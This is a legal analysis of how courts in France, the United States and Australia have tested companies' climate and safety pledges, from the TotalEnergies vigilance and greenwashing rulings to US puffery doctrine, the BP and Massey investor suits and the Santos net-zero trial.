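TotalEnergies had a better argument on Scope 3, because the law mentions subsidiaries, suppliers and subcontractors but not customers. The judges answered this by asking whether the emissions result from the company's own activity. They reasoned that companies extract oil to sell it, and that oil releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide wherever it is burned. They quoted the UK Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Finch*, a case about an oil project in Surrey: "If no oil is extracted, no combustion emissions will occur." TotalEnergies also acknowledges that it can influence its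 customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells.

TotalEnergies objects that this reasoning would make arms, aircraft and car manufacturers responsible for what their customers do. The judges' emphasis on inevitability limits that risk somewhat, because oil has little use except as fuel or as a raw material for plastics and other products, whereas a missile may never be fired. But a company that makes petrol cars would struggle to argue that its customers' emissions are less inevitable.

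The judges did not estimate how much of TotalEnergies' oil other producers would replace if it pumped less. Such an estimate matters little for a risk map, which lists the harm a company contributes to, but it will matter more when a court has to decide whether a particular measure would reduce that harm.

On this reading of the law, the plan was incomplete because its risk map covered only the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It left Scope 3 emissions, which were about ten times as large, to a separate sustainability report.

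### What the court ordered and what it refused

TotalEnergies must add its Scope 3 emissions to the risk map, along with measures relating to them, within six months of formally receiving the judgment. The claimants had wanted a penalty of 0.01% of the company's annual turnover for each day of delay, which would be €10 million a day on turnover of €100 billion. The judges imposed no penalty but ordered the company to pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards legal costs.

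The claimants also asked the judges to order TotalEnergies to cut either its oil and gas production or the resulting emissions. They proposed two sets of figures, one from a scenario by the UN's climate scientists and the other from the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario.

| Request | Base year | Oil by 2030 | Gas by 2030 | Oil by 2050 | Gas by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main request (UN scientists' scenario) | 2010 | −37% | −25% | −87% | −74% |
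| Fallback (International Energy Agency) | 2022 | −21% | −22% | −78% | −90% |

Either request would also have required TotalEnergies to stop work on new fields unless it took a final investment decision within six months. As a last resort, the claimants asked for science-based targets in five-year steps, without fixed percentages.

The judges refused because the vigilance law leaves the choice of measures to the company. Parliament had created a duty to make suitable efforts, not to achieve a particular result. A court can order a company to include appropriate measures in its plan but cannot choose them "in the company's stead". The judges also said that the 1.5°C limit is a goal that governments set in the Paris Agreement, so it wasn't the court's role to turn it into a target for TotalEnergies. They gave no separate reason for refusing to order a halt to new projects, which would have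 been another specific measure.

The claimants may still win some of these measures under Article 1252 of the Civil Code, which expressly lets a court order reasonable steps to prevent ecological damage. They had asked for the same measures under that article, but the judges postponed the claim until they know what the revised plan contains. That express power gives the claimants a better chance of winning a specific cut than the vigilance law does. TotalEnergies says the article applies only if a company is at fault, and that no law forbids it to produce and sell oil and gas.

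### Two claims of victory and an appeal

Both sides welcomed the ruling. TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had not banned new projects or ordered production cuts, and described the order to include Scope 3 as a "request". Notre Affaire à Tous' *Victory* (2026) said the court could order further measures if the new ones were inadequate. That is possible under Article 1252 but doubtful under the vigilance law, because the judges said it didn't allow them to impose specific measures.

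Press reports differed just as much. The trade magazine World Oil ran the headline *French court sides with TotalEnergies in climate lawsuit* (2026), while Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *TotalEnergies to Appeal French Court Decision Ordering it to Adapt its Business* (2026) that the company had to bring its business in line with climate goals. The second report overstates the order, which so far requires only a fuller plan.

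On 27 July TotalEnergies (2026) announced that it would appeal. It will argue again that the law covers neither climate change nor customers' activities. If it wins on either point, it should no longer have to include Scope 3 emissions. The appeal does not suspend the order, according to Le Club des Juristes' *Devoir de vigilance*. TotalEnergies had apparently not published a revised plan by early November.

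TotalEnergies' deadline can't fall before 25 December 2026. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027 for judicial supervision of the new measures, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). That hearing is before a pre-trial judge, who prepares cases for decision, so a ruling on the plan's quality will probably come later. If the company formally received the judgment after 21 July, its deadline falls after the hearing.

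### A document that judges can check

A compulsory plan lets judges examine a company's climate policy without designing one. They can check whether the plan leaves out a serious risk, whether its measures fit the risks the company has mapped, and whether the company has done what it promised. In June the judges needed only to find an omission in TotalEnergies' plan, and the company's own figures showed how large it was. They did not have to look for a required percentage cut in emissions, as the Dutch appeal judges did. Laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks could allow similar checks.

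A statutory plan is also harder for a company to get out of than a voluntary promise. The company can weaken a voluntary target, or stop making a claim if a court finds it misleading, as another court found TotalEnergies' advertising to be in 2025. But under the vigilance law, as the Paris judges read it, TotalEnergies must keep Scope 3 in its plan and include measures to deal with it.

A court will find it harder to avoid choosing a number when it judges whether measures fit the risks. The judges understood from TotalEnergies' figures that its Scope 3 emissions would rise to about 400 million tonnes by 2030, 17% more than in 2024. Suppose the revised plan lists these emissions as a serious risk and responds with more biofuels and electricity, while total emissions still rise. A judge could find the plan inconsistent without choosing a percentage, because it would increase a risk it identifies.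 But if TotalEnergies promised to cut Scope 3 emissions by 5%, the judge would need some standard to decide whether that was enough.

Columbia Law School describes two possibilities for the next stage. The judges may ask only whether the measures meet the statute's requirements, or they may find that answering this requires comparing the measures with recognised climate pathways. The judgment fits the narrower approach better, because it doesn't allow the court to set a target. But the statute requires "appropriate" measures, and it is hard to judge what is appropriate without some idea of how much needs to change.

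### What stops the plan from becoming a formality?

TotalEnergies has said it will complete its plan "notably by drawing on its sustainability report", which describes how it helps customers to emit less. The law allows a vigilance plan to refer to that report. But the company had already referred readers to the report for its Scope 3 emissions, and the judges still found the plan incomplete and noted that it contained no measures to address those emissions. If the company can comply by copying the existing text into the plan, the judgment will have changed little except where the information appears.

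*Mapping the Future* (2026), a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the new measures "cannot be cosmetic". The judgment supports this, since under it courts can check that measures are reasonable, concrete and consistent and that the company carries them out. But TotalEnergies still has considerable freedom in drawing up its risk map. It can choose which scenarios to use to judge how serious the risk is. It can also choose how to treat sales of oil fields, which can remove emissions from the map without reducing them.

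The duty to carry out the plan gives outsiders something to enforce, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that says it will close a refinery by 2029 can face a lawsuit if the refinery is still running in 2030, whereas one that says it will "support its customers' transition" faces much less legal risk. The requirement for concrete measures counters that incentive, provided someone is willing to go to court over vague ones.

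The law appoints no regulator to check the plans, so campaign groups do most of the checking, and it is slow. Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) says that the first decision on whether a company's plan met the law came only in late 2023, that critics considered many plans weak, and that some companies had none. The TotalEnergies case took more than six years to reach judgment, during which the company published six plans by the claimants' count. The judges examined a recent one, so the company couldn't end the case just by publishing a new version. But the claimants had to keep updating their criticisms, and the company has so far lost only €100,000 in costs. A daily penalty would give it a much stronger reason to meet the next deadline.

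### What the EU kept

The EU's corporate due diligence directive of June 2024 took the French law as a model but went further on climate. Article 22 required large companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan. The claimants' last-resort request to the Paris court closely followed that article, including its targets in five-year steps.

The EU's simplification package of 2025 and 2026, known as the Omnibus, removes Article 22. According to the Paris judges, it also limits the directive to larger companies, lets companies look for risks less thoroughly, and leaves civil liability to each country. The directive will not apply to companies until July 2029, so no company will ever have to produce a plan under Article 22.

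The general duty to identify and deal with harm to the environment remains. The Paris judges think it still covers climate change, because the directive's annex prohibits harmful emissions that endanger health or seriously damage ecosystems. They called it "undeniable" that these include greenhouse gases, which is too confident. TotalEnergies argued that lawmakers put climate change in a separate article because the general duty didn't cover it. If so, little of the climate duty remains once Article 22 is gone. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

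Even if the Paris judges are right about the directive, it may not cover Scope 3 emissions. TotalEnergies says the directive excludes customers' activities, and the judges relied on French law for their Scope 3 finding. EU countries may keep stricter rules, and Verfassungsblog concludes that the judgment has protected the French law from the EU's retreat. That protection depends on the appeal and on the French parliament, because France still has to bring its law into line with the directive, and companies could use that change to ask for a narrower law.

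## When do American courts treat a corporate pledge as puffery?

American federal law has no equivalent of the French vigilance plan, so people who doubt a company's pledge usually have to challenge the pledge itself. Companies often answer that the words were puffery, meaning sales talk too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on. Whether this defense works depends on how easily someone could check the words against the facts and on whether an investor or a consumer is suing.

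### What investors and consumers must prove

Investors mostly sue under Rule 10b-5, a federal rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. According to *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Pension Reserves Investment Trust v. Massey Energy Company* (Berger, 2012), they must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must also prove that the company intended to deceive, or was so reckless that it must have seen the danger. Finally, they must prove that the statement was connected to a trade in the company's securities, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a financial loss.

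Few shareholders read sustainability reports before buying shares, but judges usually presume reliance if the stock trades in an efficient market, because the price reflects the company's public statements.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to identify each misleading statement when they sue and to give facts that support a "strong inference" of intent. They must normally do this before they can demand internal documents, so judges dismiss many suits early at the company's request. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true. Most of the rulings below were made at this stage, so a statement that "survived" is one the investors could go on to try to prove false.

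State consumer law usually requires less of plaintiffs. Deahl (2024) explains in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* that the consumer statute of Washington, D.C., is an especially generous example.

| | Investor suit under Rule 10b-5 | D.C. consumer statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the securities | Consumers, and public interest groups on their behalf |
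| The statement | False or misleading about a material fact | Has a tendency to mislead about a material fact |
| Intent | Intent to deceive or severe recklessness | Not needed under the main provisions |
| Reliance | Needed, but often presumed | Not needed; nobody has to have been misled |
| Loss | A loss that the statement caused | Not needed |

### Puffery

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, judges in investor suits dismiss a statement as puffery if it is too vague to prove or disprove, expresses general optimism about performance, or offers a projection as an opinion or without a date. They usually reason that vague statements do not move share prices and so cannot be material.

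Puffery includes matters of taste, like a pizza chain's claim to have better pizza, and plainly false claims that nobody believes, like the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings.

Courts disagree about words that fall between opinion and fact. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned a jury's verdict against a bakery that had called its bread "local" in Utah, although it baked the bread in other states. The court reasoned that nobody could verify the claim. Deahl, writing for D.C.'s highest court, rejected that approach, reasoning that people can argue about how near "local" has to be, but bread from Alaska is not local in Utah. The same reasoning applies to "clean", "sustainable" and "safe", because people can dispute exactly what these words cover and still agree that they exclude some things.

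### Forecasts with warnings attached

The 1995 statute also gives companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans and objectives. A company is not liable to private investors for such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and gives meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Because the statute joins these protections with "or", most judges have held that adequate warnings protect even an insincere forecast.

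The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the past or present. If a company announces that it has cut emissions by 10% and will cut them by another 20%, only the statement about future cuts qualifies. The safe harbour also doesn't apply to initial public offerings, enforcement by the SEC, or claims under state consumer law.

A company's warnings must not understate the risk. Massey Energy, a coal producer, told investors that safety violations "occur from time to time" in mining. Investors who sued the company alleged that, in the first quarter of 2010, one of its mines received 124 citations and inspectors shut down parts of it seven times. Judge Berger let them challenge the phrase because it suggested that violations were occasional.

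### Beliefs and omissions

In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can sue over a stated opinion if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits facts about how the speaker formed it that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A company that says "we believe we comply" after its own lawyers have advised the opposite has probably misled its investors. *Omnicare* concerned share offerings, but most appeals courts also apply its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

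Small changes in wording can matter. In 2018, a Texas judge dismissed a suit over the safety of Anadarko's gas wells, with permission to refile. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action*, she found only one of the challenged statements, a flat claim of compliance, specific enough to sue over. She treated a stated belief in compliance as opinion and other claims as "corporate cheerleading".

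An earlier case about a stated belief had the opposite outcome. After oil leaked from a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska in 2006, investors challenged the company's stated belief that it complied with environmental law. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* reports that the appeals court let that claim proceed, but not one over the chief executive's praise for BP's "world class" leak detection. The court ruled in 2014, before *Omnicare*, but a court could reach the same result today if managers knew of facts that undercut the belief.

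In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't use Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even where another rule required disclosure. They can still sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Rule 10b-5 therefore doesn't require an oil company that never mentions its safety system to tell investors about it, but the company would mislead them if it claimed that the system covered every site when it excluded the riskiest ones.

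### BP after Deepwater Horizon

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then gave BP ten recommendations for preventing such accidents. BP accepted the panel's advice and announced a new operating management system for the whole company. In April 2010 a blowout at its Macondo well killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. BP's American-traded shares had lost 48% of their value by the end of May.

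A Texas judge dismissed some of the resulting investor claims in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (Ellison, 2012) but let those based on twelve statements proceed. The statements concerned BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, its ability to contain a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and the rate at which oil was escaping. According to The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012), the judge also found that investors had adequately alleged intent on the part of Tony Hayward, the chief executive.

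Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas offers guidance as to the types of representations* quotes both puffery and statements that investors could sue over. The judge thought BP's statement that the new system "helps ensure that a rigorous approach to safe operations continues to be taken" was too general. But he let investors sue over BP's claim to have "made real progress" on process safety since violations at a refinery. Although that phrase sounds almost as vague, outside investigators had listed BP's failings, so anyone could compare the claimed progress with the list.

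The investors then revised their claims with more detail, alleging that the new system applied only to rigs BP owned (Ellison, 2013, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*). In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs at six of BP's seven Gulf wells, including the Deepwater Horizon rig. BP's 2008 annual report had listed the Gulf among the sites that "completed the transition" to the system that year. The investors alleged that this was untrue, and that Hayward had received a report to that effect a month before BP filed the annual report. The judge dismissed some of the revised claims and kept others.

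The investors then had trouble proving their loss. For example, if the market thinks a disaster that would cost $20 a share has a 1% chance of happening, the share price is about 20 cents lower than it would be with no risk. If the true chance is 5%, the price should be $1 lower. Buyers misled by a safety statement have then overpaid by 80 cents, but they lose nearly $20 when the disaster happens.

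Judge Ellison refused to let investors who had bought BP shares before the explosion sue as a class, because some of them might have bought even if they had known the true risk. An appeals court agreed in 2015, so the claims about BP's safety practices, which had survived the puffery defence, won nothing for investors as a class. Ellison did certify a class of people who bought after the explosion, when BP was saying that up to 5,000 barrels a day were escaping. Government scientists later put the figure more than ten times higher. BP settled with that class for $175 million, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment to February 2017.

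### Massey's injury rate

Two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. After a fatal fire in 2006, Massey had told investors that it put safety first and production second. As evidence, it cited its rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of normal work, measured per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year.

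| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate Massey first reported | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| Rate it admitted in September 2010 | 2.63 | 2.52 | 2.33 |

Massey had called its 2009 rate its best ever, but the corrected rate was worse than the figure it first gave for 2007. Massey blamed lapses in its reporting. Former miners said the company had discouraged injured workers from filling in the paperwork, and the chief executive's pay depended partly on the rate.

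Berger refused to dismiss any of the investors' claims. She had little difficulty with the injury rate, a number that Massey had admitted was wrong. Massey argued that investors could have found its violations on the safety regulator's website. Berger replied that whether the website had corrected the market's impression was a question of fact, which she couldn't settle before the evidence was in.

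More surprisingly, she also declined to treat general statements as puffery, including that safety was "job one every day" and that Massey was a recognised industry leader in safety. She reasoned that they were testable descriptions of the company's record and current aims, not predictions. Investors alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. Massey had told investors that "a safe mine is a profitable mine", so it could hardly argue that safety was irrelevant to the share price. Under her ruling, a general statement can survive a puffery defence if the company uses it to sell shares and its record flatly contradicts it.

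Massey's investors settled for $265 million, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, a page by Labaton, the law firm that represented them. In 2015, a jury convicted the chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of making false statements to investors. Prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter test than the investors faced.

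### The climate cases

New York's suit against Exxon shows that a plaintiff can lose even when the company's statement is too specific to be puffery. Exxon had told investors that it allowed for future climate rules by assuming a cost for carbon emissions of up to $80 a ton by 2040. When it worked out the costs of particular projects, it often used lower figures. Exxon replied that it used the first set of figures to forecast world energy demand and the second to estimate the emissions costs a project would actually incur.

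New York law did not require the state to prove intent or reliance in its case against Exxon, but the state still lost at trial in December 2019. The judge found that Exxon had made no material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. The state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled.

In *Ramirez v. Exxon*, a pension fund made a similar argument in federal court in Texas, along with claims about the value of Exxon's oil and gas assets. The judge let most of the suit proceed in 2018 and allowed a class action on part of it in 2023, nearly seven years after the case began.

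Massachusetts sued Exxon in October 2019, accusing it of misleading investors and consumers, partly by presenting its fuels as greener than they were. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2021. The next year, the state's highest court rejected Exxon's attempt to end it under a law that protects people from being sued for petitioning the government.

Delaware's 2020 suit against BP, Exxon and other companies has gone less well. In January 2024 a judge ruled that federal law blocked claims for harm from emissions outside the state. She let the state pursue claims for harm from emissions within Delaware, but found that it had largely filed its consumer fraud claims too late or without enough detail. Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case Against Exxon* (2026) reported in September that none of the governments' suits for climate damages and deception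 had reached trial.

The most useful ruling on targets came in August 2024, when D.C.'s highest court revived a lawsuit about plastic that Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, had brought against Coca-Cola. The suit challenged statements that included targets to make all of the company's packaging recyclable by 2025 and, by 2030, to use at least 50% recycled material in that packaging and help collect and recycle a bottle or can for each one it sold. A trial judge had dismissed the suit, ruling that the statements were aspirations.

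Deahl reasoned that an aspiration can also be a statement about what the speaker intends now. He compared Coca-Cola to a husband who promises his wife to do what it takes to lose weight, never means to change his diet, and repeats the promise halfway through the year. She can fairly feel deceived whatever he ends up weighing. Earth Island could therefore win by proving that Coca-Cola never meant to do anything capable of meeting its targets, but not merely by showing that the company missed one. The court did not decide what Coca-Cola had intended.

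The safe harbour works differently. In an investor suit, adequate warnings might protect Coca-Cola's 2030 targets even if the company did not intend to meet them, but in the D.C. consumer suit that lack of intent is what makes the targets deceptive.

### Five sentences, from vague to specific

The list below ranks statements from hardest to easiest to challenge, assuming each is untrue or insincere. It also draws on a case about the telecoms company Level 3. Simpson Thacher (2012) reports that a federal appeals court dismissed most of the company's assurances about merging acquired businesses as puffery but found three factual.

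| Statement | How a court would probably treat it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to safety." | Usually puffery in an investor suit, unless the company's record flatly contradicts it; in D.C., usually a question for a jury | BP (2012), Massey, Earth Island |
| "We aim to halve serious accidents by 2030." | Protected from investors if the warnings are meaningful; misleading to D.C. consumers if the company has no intention of trying | The 1995 statute, Earth Island |
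| "We believe we comply with all safety rules." | An opinion, but misleading if insincere or if the company hides facts that undercut it | *Omnicare*, Anadarko |
| "We have made real progress on the inspectors' findings." | Often a statement of fact, if there is a list to compare it with | BP (2012) |
| "We completed all ten recommendations by 30 June." | A statement of fact | Massey's injury rates, Level 3 |

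Investors can still lose when a statement is factual. Level 3's investors lost because they hadn't alleged enough to show intent. A company that completed the ten recommendations takes little legal risk by publishing the last sentence, and readers learn far more from it than from the first.

### What *Suncor* could change

In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder County*, in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon and Suncor over the local costs of climate change. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists the claims as nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and unjust enrichment. In support of these claims, Boulder says the companies misled the public, including through advertising, and so increased the use of fossil fuels, which warmed the climate and raised Boulder's costs.

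The companies argue that federal law bars state claims over emissions that cross state borders. Boulder answers that it is seeking compensation for deception, not trying to regulate emissions. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that Boulder's case is much stronger if the justices accept that description. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case as Trump administration urges court* (2026), even liberal justices asked whether suing over deceptive marketing would have the same effect as ordering emission cuts.

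*Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan asked the companies' lawyer whether federal law should also have blocked the states' tobacco suits. He replied that those involved "a more traditional misrepresentation claim", which suggests that some deception suits would survive even if his clients won. A driver who paid extra for petrol because of a false green label has lost money whether or not the climate warms, so federal law is much less likely to block that kind of claim than Boulder's. Parts of the Massachusetts case and all of Earth Island's resemble the driver's claim, while Delaware's claims for climate damage resemble Boulder's. Investor suits under Rule 10b-5 rest on federal law, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

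A broad Supreme Court ruling for the oil companies would end "essentially all" of the roughly two dozen damages suits like Boulder's, a law professor says in KUNC's *Boulder’s climate case gets its most consequential audience yet* (2026). But the justices may decide that they lack jurisdiction because the Colorado case isn't finished. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, and a 4–4 split would let Boulder's suit continue, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that a decision is not expected before spring 2027.

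### Silence or empty promises?

Companies argue that if every ambitious target can lead to a lawsuit, they will stop announcing targets. *Macquarie* strengthens this worry, because silence is the safest course under Rule 10b-5. Even weak lawsuits are expensive to defend, and Paul, Weiss values the puffery doctrine because it lets judges dismiss them before the parties exchange documents. Business groups supporting Coca-Cola added that companies have a constitutional right to speak on public questions. Deahl replied that this right doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, though a court would have to word any order carefully.

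One legal treatise criticizes the puffery rule as a seller's "privilege to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific". The rule gives companies a reason to replace statements that outsiders can check with ones they can't. Companies also spend heavily on vague green and safety messages, presumably because they expect people to believe them.

The D.C. court's test addresses part of the companies' worry, because a company that sincerely tries and fails has not misled anyone. But judging a company's sincerity usually requires reading its internal documents, which brings back the cost that the puffery doctrine is meant to avoid. Earth Island limited that cost by seeking no damages, only a declaration and an order about statements Coca-Cola was still making. The threat of such an order is less likely to silence an honest company than the threat of a settlement like Massey's, but it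 also does less to deter a dishonest company, which can keep making a claim until someone sues and then withdraw it.

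## How have courts elsewhere tested net-zero and clean-energy claims?

Two recent court cases over oil and gas companies' net-zero ambitions had opposite results. TotalEnergies lost in Paris in October 2025, and the Australian gas producer Santos won in Sydney in February 2026. Unlike American investors, the claimants in these cases did not have to prove an intent to deceive.

### Santos: clean gas and clean hydrogen

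ACCR, the shareholder group behind the 2026 resolution on BP's spending, sued Santos in 2021. It owned shares in the company but sought no damages, only an injunction and declarations that Santos had broken the law. Justice Markovic dismissed the whole case after a 15-day trial (*Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*, Federal Court of Australia, 2026).

ACCR challenged three sets of claims, which Santos had made in a presentation to investors in December 2020 and in its annual report and climate report the following February:

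- that natural gas provides "clean energy"
- that Santos could make "clean" or "zero-emissions" hydrogen from gas
- that it had a credible plan to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26% to 30% by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2040

Justice Markovic first had to decide what kind of reader Santos was addressing. Both sides agreed that the audience was current and future investors, financial institutions and corporate advisers. Santos argued that this was a narrow group who followed the energy industry closely. ACCR pointed out that about 80% of the company's shareholders held fewer than 5,000 shares each. Markovic chose a standard between the two, a reasonable investor who had no scientific training and might have read only one of the three documents, but who was interested in climate change and expected that a company's route to a distant target would change.

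On gas, ACCR cited a dictionary that defines "clean fuel" as one producing "minimal greenhouse gas emissions". By its figures, customers burning Santos's gas emitted 28.6 million tonnes in 2019–20, compared with 7.74 million from the company's own operations. The judge found that in context "clean" meant cleaner than coal and diesel. The annual report described gas as one of the "cleaner fuels" and included a Scope 3 target, and ordinary people know that burning gas causes emissions. She added that "minimal" does not mean none. That point doesn't quite answer ACCR's complaint, which was that the emissions were substantial. By Santos's own account, gas emits half as much as coal when used to generate electricity.

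The hydrogen was "blue" hydrogen, which companies make from natural gas while capturing and storing most of the carbon dioxide. Experts on both sides agreed that some of the carbon dioxide escapes. Markovic held that investors would have understood "zero-emissions" to mean no net emissions, with offsets covering the remainder, because Santos had written about offsets in its climate reports for years and sometimes called the hydrogen "carbon neutral". Santos's expert, Mr Snow, could not name a publication that called blue hydrogen "zero emissions", and had co-written an article saying it was not. But he testified that people in the industry used these terms loosely, and Markovic accepted his evidence.

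This is the least convincing part of her ruling. She found that some investors read only one document and that some did not know the industry's terms, yet she expected them to infer the word "net".

### Reasonable grounds for a 2040 target

Australian law treats a company's statement about the future as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for making it. The company must have known of those grounds when it made the statement, and they must be good enough to persuade a reasonable person, so sincere belief is not enough. Whether the company broke the law therefore does not depend on whether its prediction comes true.

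The company must also produce some evidence of its grounds, or the law assumes that it had none. The judge then decides on all the evidence whether the grounds were reasonable. Ashurst's *Federal Court sets the standard for corporate climate commitments* describes this as a duty to prove reasonable grounds, but the burden described in the judgment is lighter.

Santos called managers who had worked on the plan, and ACCR's lawyers cross-examined them. Their evidence included estimates that electrifying sites in the Cooper Basin gas fields would save 0.12 million tonnes a year, and that burning hydrogen there instead of gas would save about 0.43 million more. ACCR accepted these figures, except that the second left out the emissions from making the hydrogen. Those emissions depend on how much carbon Santos can capture. If making the hydrogen produces as much carbon dioxide as burning the gas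 it replaces, capturing 90% of it would leave a saving of 0.39 million tonnes, and capturing 60% would leave 0.26 million.

Brett Woods, a senior manager, also testified that Santos could have bought credits to cover a shortfall. At the 2020 price of A$5 to A$10 a tonne, offsetting 2 million tonnes would have cost A$10 million to A$20 million. If a court accepts that a company can reach net zero by buying credits, the company needs much weaker grounds for a net-zero target than for a promise to cut its own emissions by the same amount.

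ACCR argued that Santos had rushed the work in a matter of weeks. Professor Collis, a strategy expert whose evidence both sides used, said that a thorough review usually takes at least four or five months and sometimes twelve. The judge found that the targets had grown out of work the company had been doing since 2016. She also accepted Collis's view that a 20-year plan has to include assumptions about markets, technology and government policy, though he agreed that a company must still test them. She cited an earlier decision that a careful process doesn't guarantee reasonable grounds, but that a judge needs some specific evidence before concluding that experienced people who followed one all got it wrong.

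ACCR's remaining complaint was about what Santos had not told investors. ACCR said the plan left out the emissions from making hydrogen and the growth in production after 2025, and counted savings from projects that were "speculative", "nominal" or "notional". Under Australian law, silence can be misleading, but only if the circumstances give people reason to expect disclosure.

The judge rejected these claims too. She read the 2040 target as a prediction of what Santos could do "if markets, technologies and regulatory regimes emerge as anticipated", according to AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*. HFW's *It ain't easy proving greenwashing* adds that she did not consider calling a plan "realistic" a promise that it would succeed. Investors who understand a target this way have less reason to expect a full list of assumptions. This reasoning fits assumptions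 about future markets better than it fits the hydrogen estimate, because everyone involved could have known in 2020 that making hydrogen from gas releases carbon dioxide.

Markovic ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. ACCR said it accepted the findings and would study the judgment before considering its options, which left open an appeal. It complained that the ruling puts "an enormous burden on investors to interrogate the true meaning of corporate disclosures".

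### Three pages on TotalEnergies' retail website

In March 2022 Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued TotalEnergies and its French gas and electricity subsidiary over the advertising that followed the parent company's 2021 name change. They won in part on 23 October 2025. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), no court had previously found a large oil company liable for misleading the public about its climate strategy.

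The victory was narrow. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) went through 44 messages one at a time and found three of them misleading.

| Subject | Messages | Did not contain the disputed claims | Informed the public but did not sell anything | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality and the energy transition | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Natural gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

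All three misleading messages appeared on the website where French households sign up for gas and electricity. One announced the new name and said the group aimed to become "a major player in the energy transition" and to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society". Another listed the 2050 ambition among "5 good reasons to choose us". The third, under the slogan "More energy, less emissions", was still online in a section about sustainable development.

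TotalEnergies argued that an ambition is not a commitment, but the judges replied that the two words mean the same thing to a consumer. They also found that the company was using "carbon neutrality" in the Paris Agreement's sense, a worldwide balance that climate scientists say requires burning less fossil fuel. Under its own scenario, however, TotalEnergies would keep investing in oil and gas and increase its total energy production by 4% a year until 2030.

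The judges expressly declined to decide whether that scenario was sound. They held TotalEnergies liable because it had not told customers about the scenario, so customers could believe that buying its energy supported the path that scientists recommend.

The associations also had to show that the messages were likely to affect what people bought. TotalEnergies produced a survey in which price was the deciding factor. The judges answered that consumers increasingly consider the environment as well, but cited no survey or sales figures for this.

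The judges rejected the complaints about gas and biofuels without ruling on whether TotalEnergies' claims were true. The company had said in posts that gas emits the least greenhouse gas of any fossil fuel and that biofuels cut emissions by at least 50%. French consumer law covers only messages directly connected with selling to consumers, and the judges treated these posts as information about the group's strategy. They also refused to search for messages that implied a path compatible with 1.5°C of warming, because the associations had not identified the wording precisely enough. Finally, they rejected for lack of proof the claim that the posts had harmed the atmosphere by encouraging people to use more gas and biofuels.

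The court gave TotalEnergies a month to remove the one message still online, after which it would owe €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days. The company also had to post a link to the decision on its retail home page for 180 days. It had to pay each of the three associations €8,000 in damages, plus €15,000 towards their combined costs, for a total of €39,000. The judges refused to make it add a warning about fossil fuels to its future climate advertising.

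Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) points out that the distinction between commercial and corporate messages is not absolute. The judges said that a message on the parent company's website could count as advertising, but found that none did in this case. A company therefore has good reason to move its slogans from the page where it sells electricity to its corporate site or Facebook account, where the same households may read them.

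### KLM and "sustainable" flying

The airline KLM lost more heavily under the Dutch version of the same EU consumer rules. The Dutch foundation Fossielvrij ("Fossil Free") sued it over 19 advertising statements. Thirteen suggested that flying was or could become sustainable, and six suggested that customers could pay extra to compensate for part of a flight's effect on the climate.

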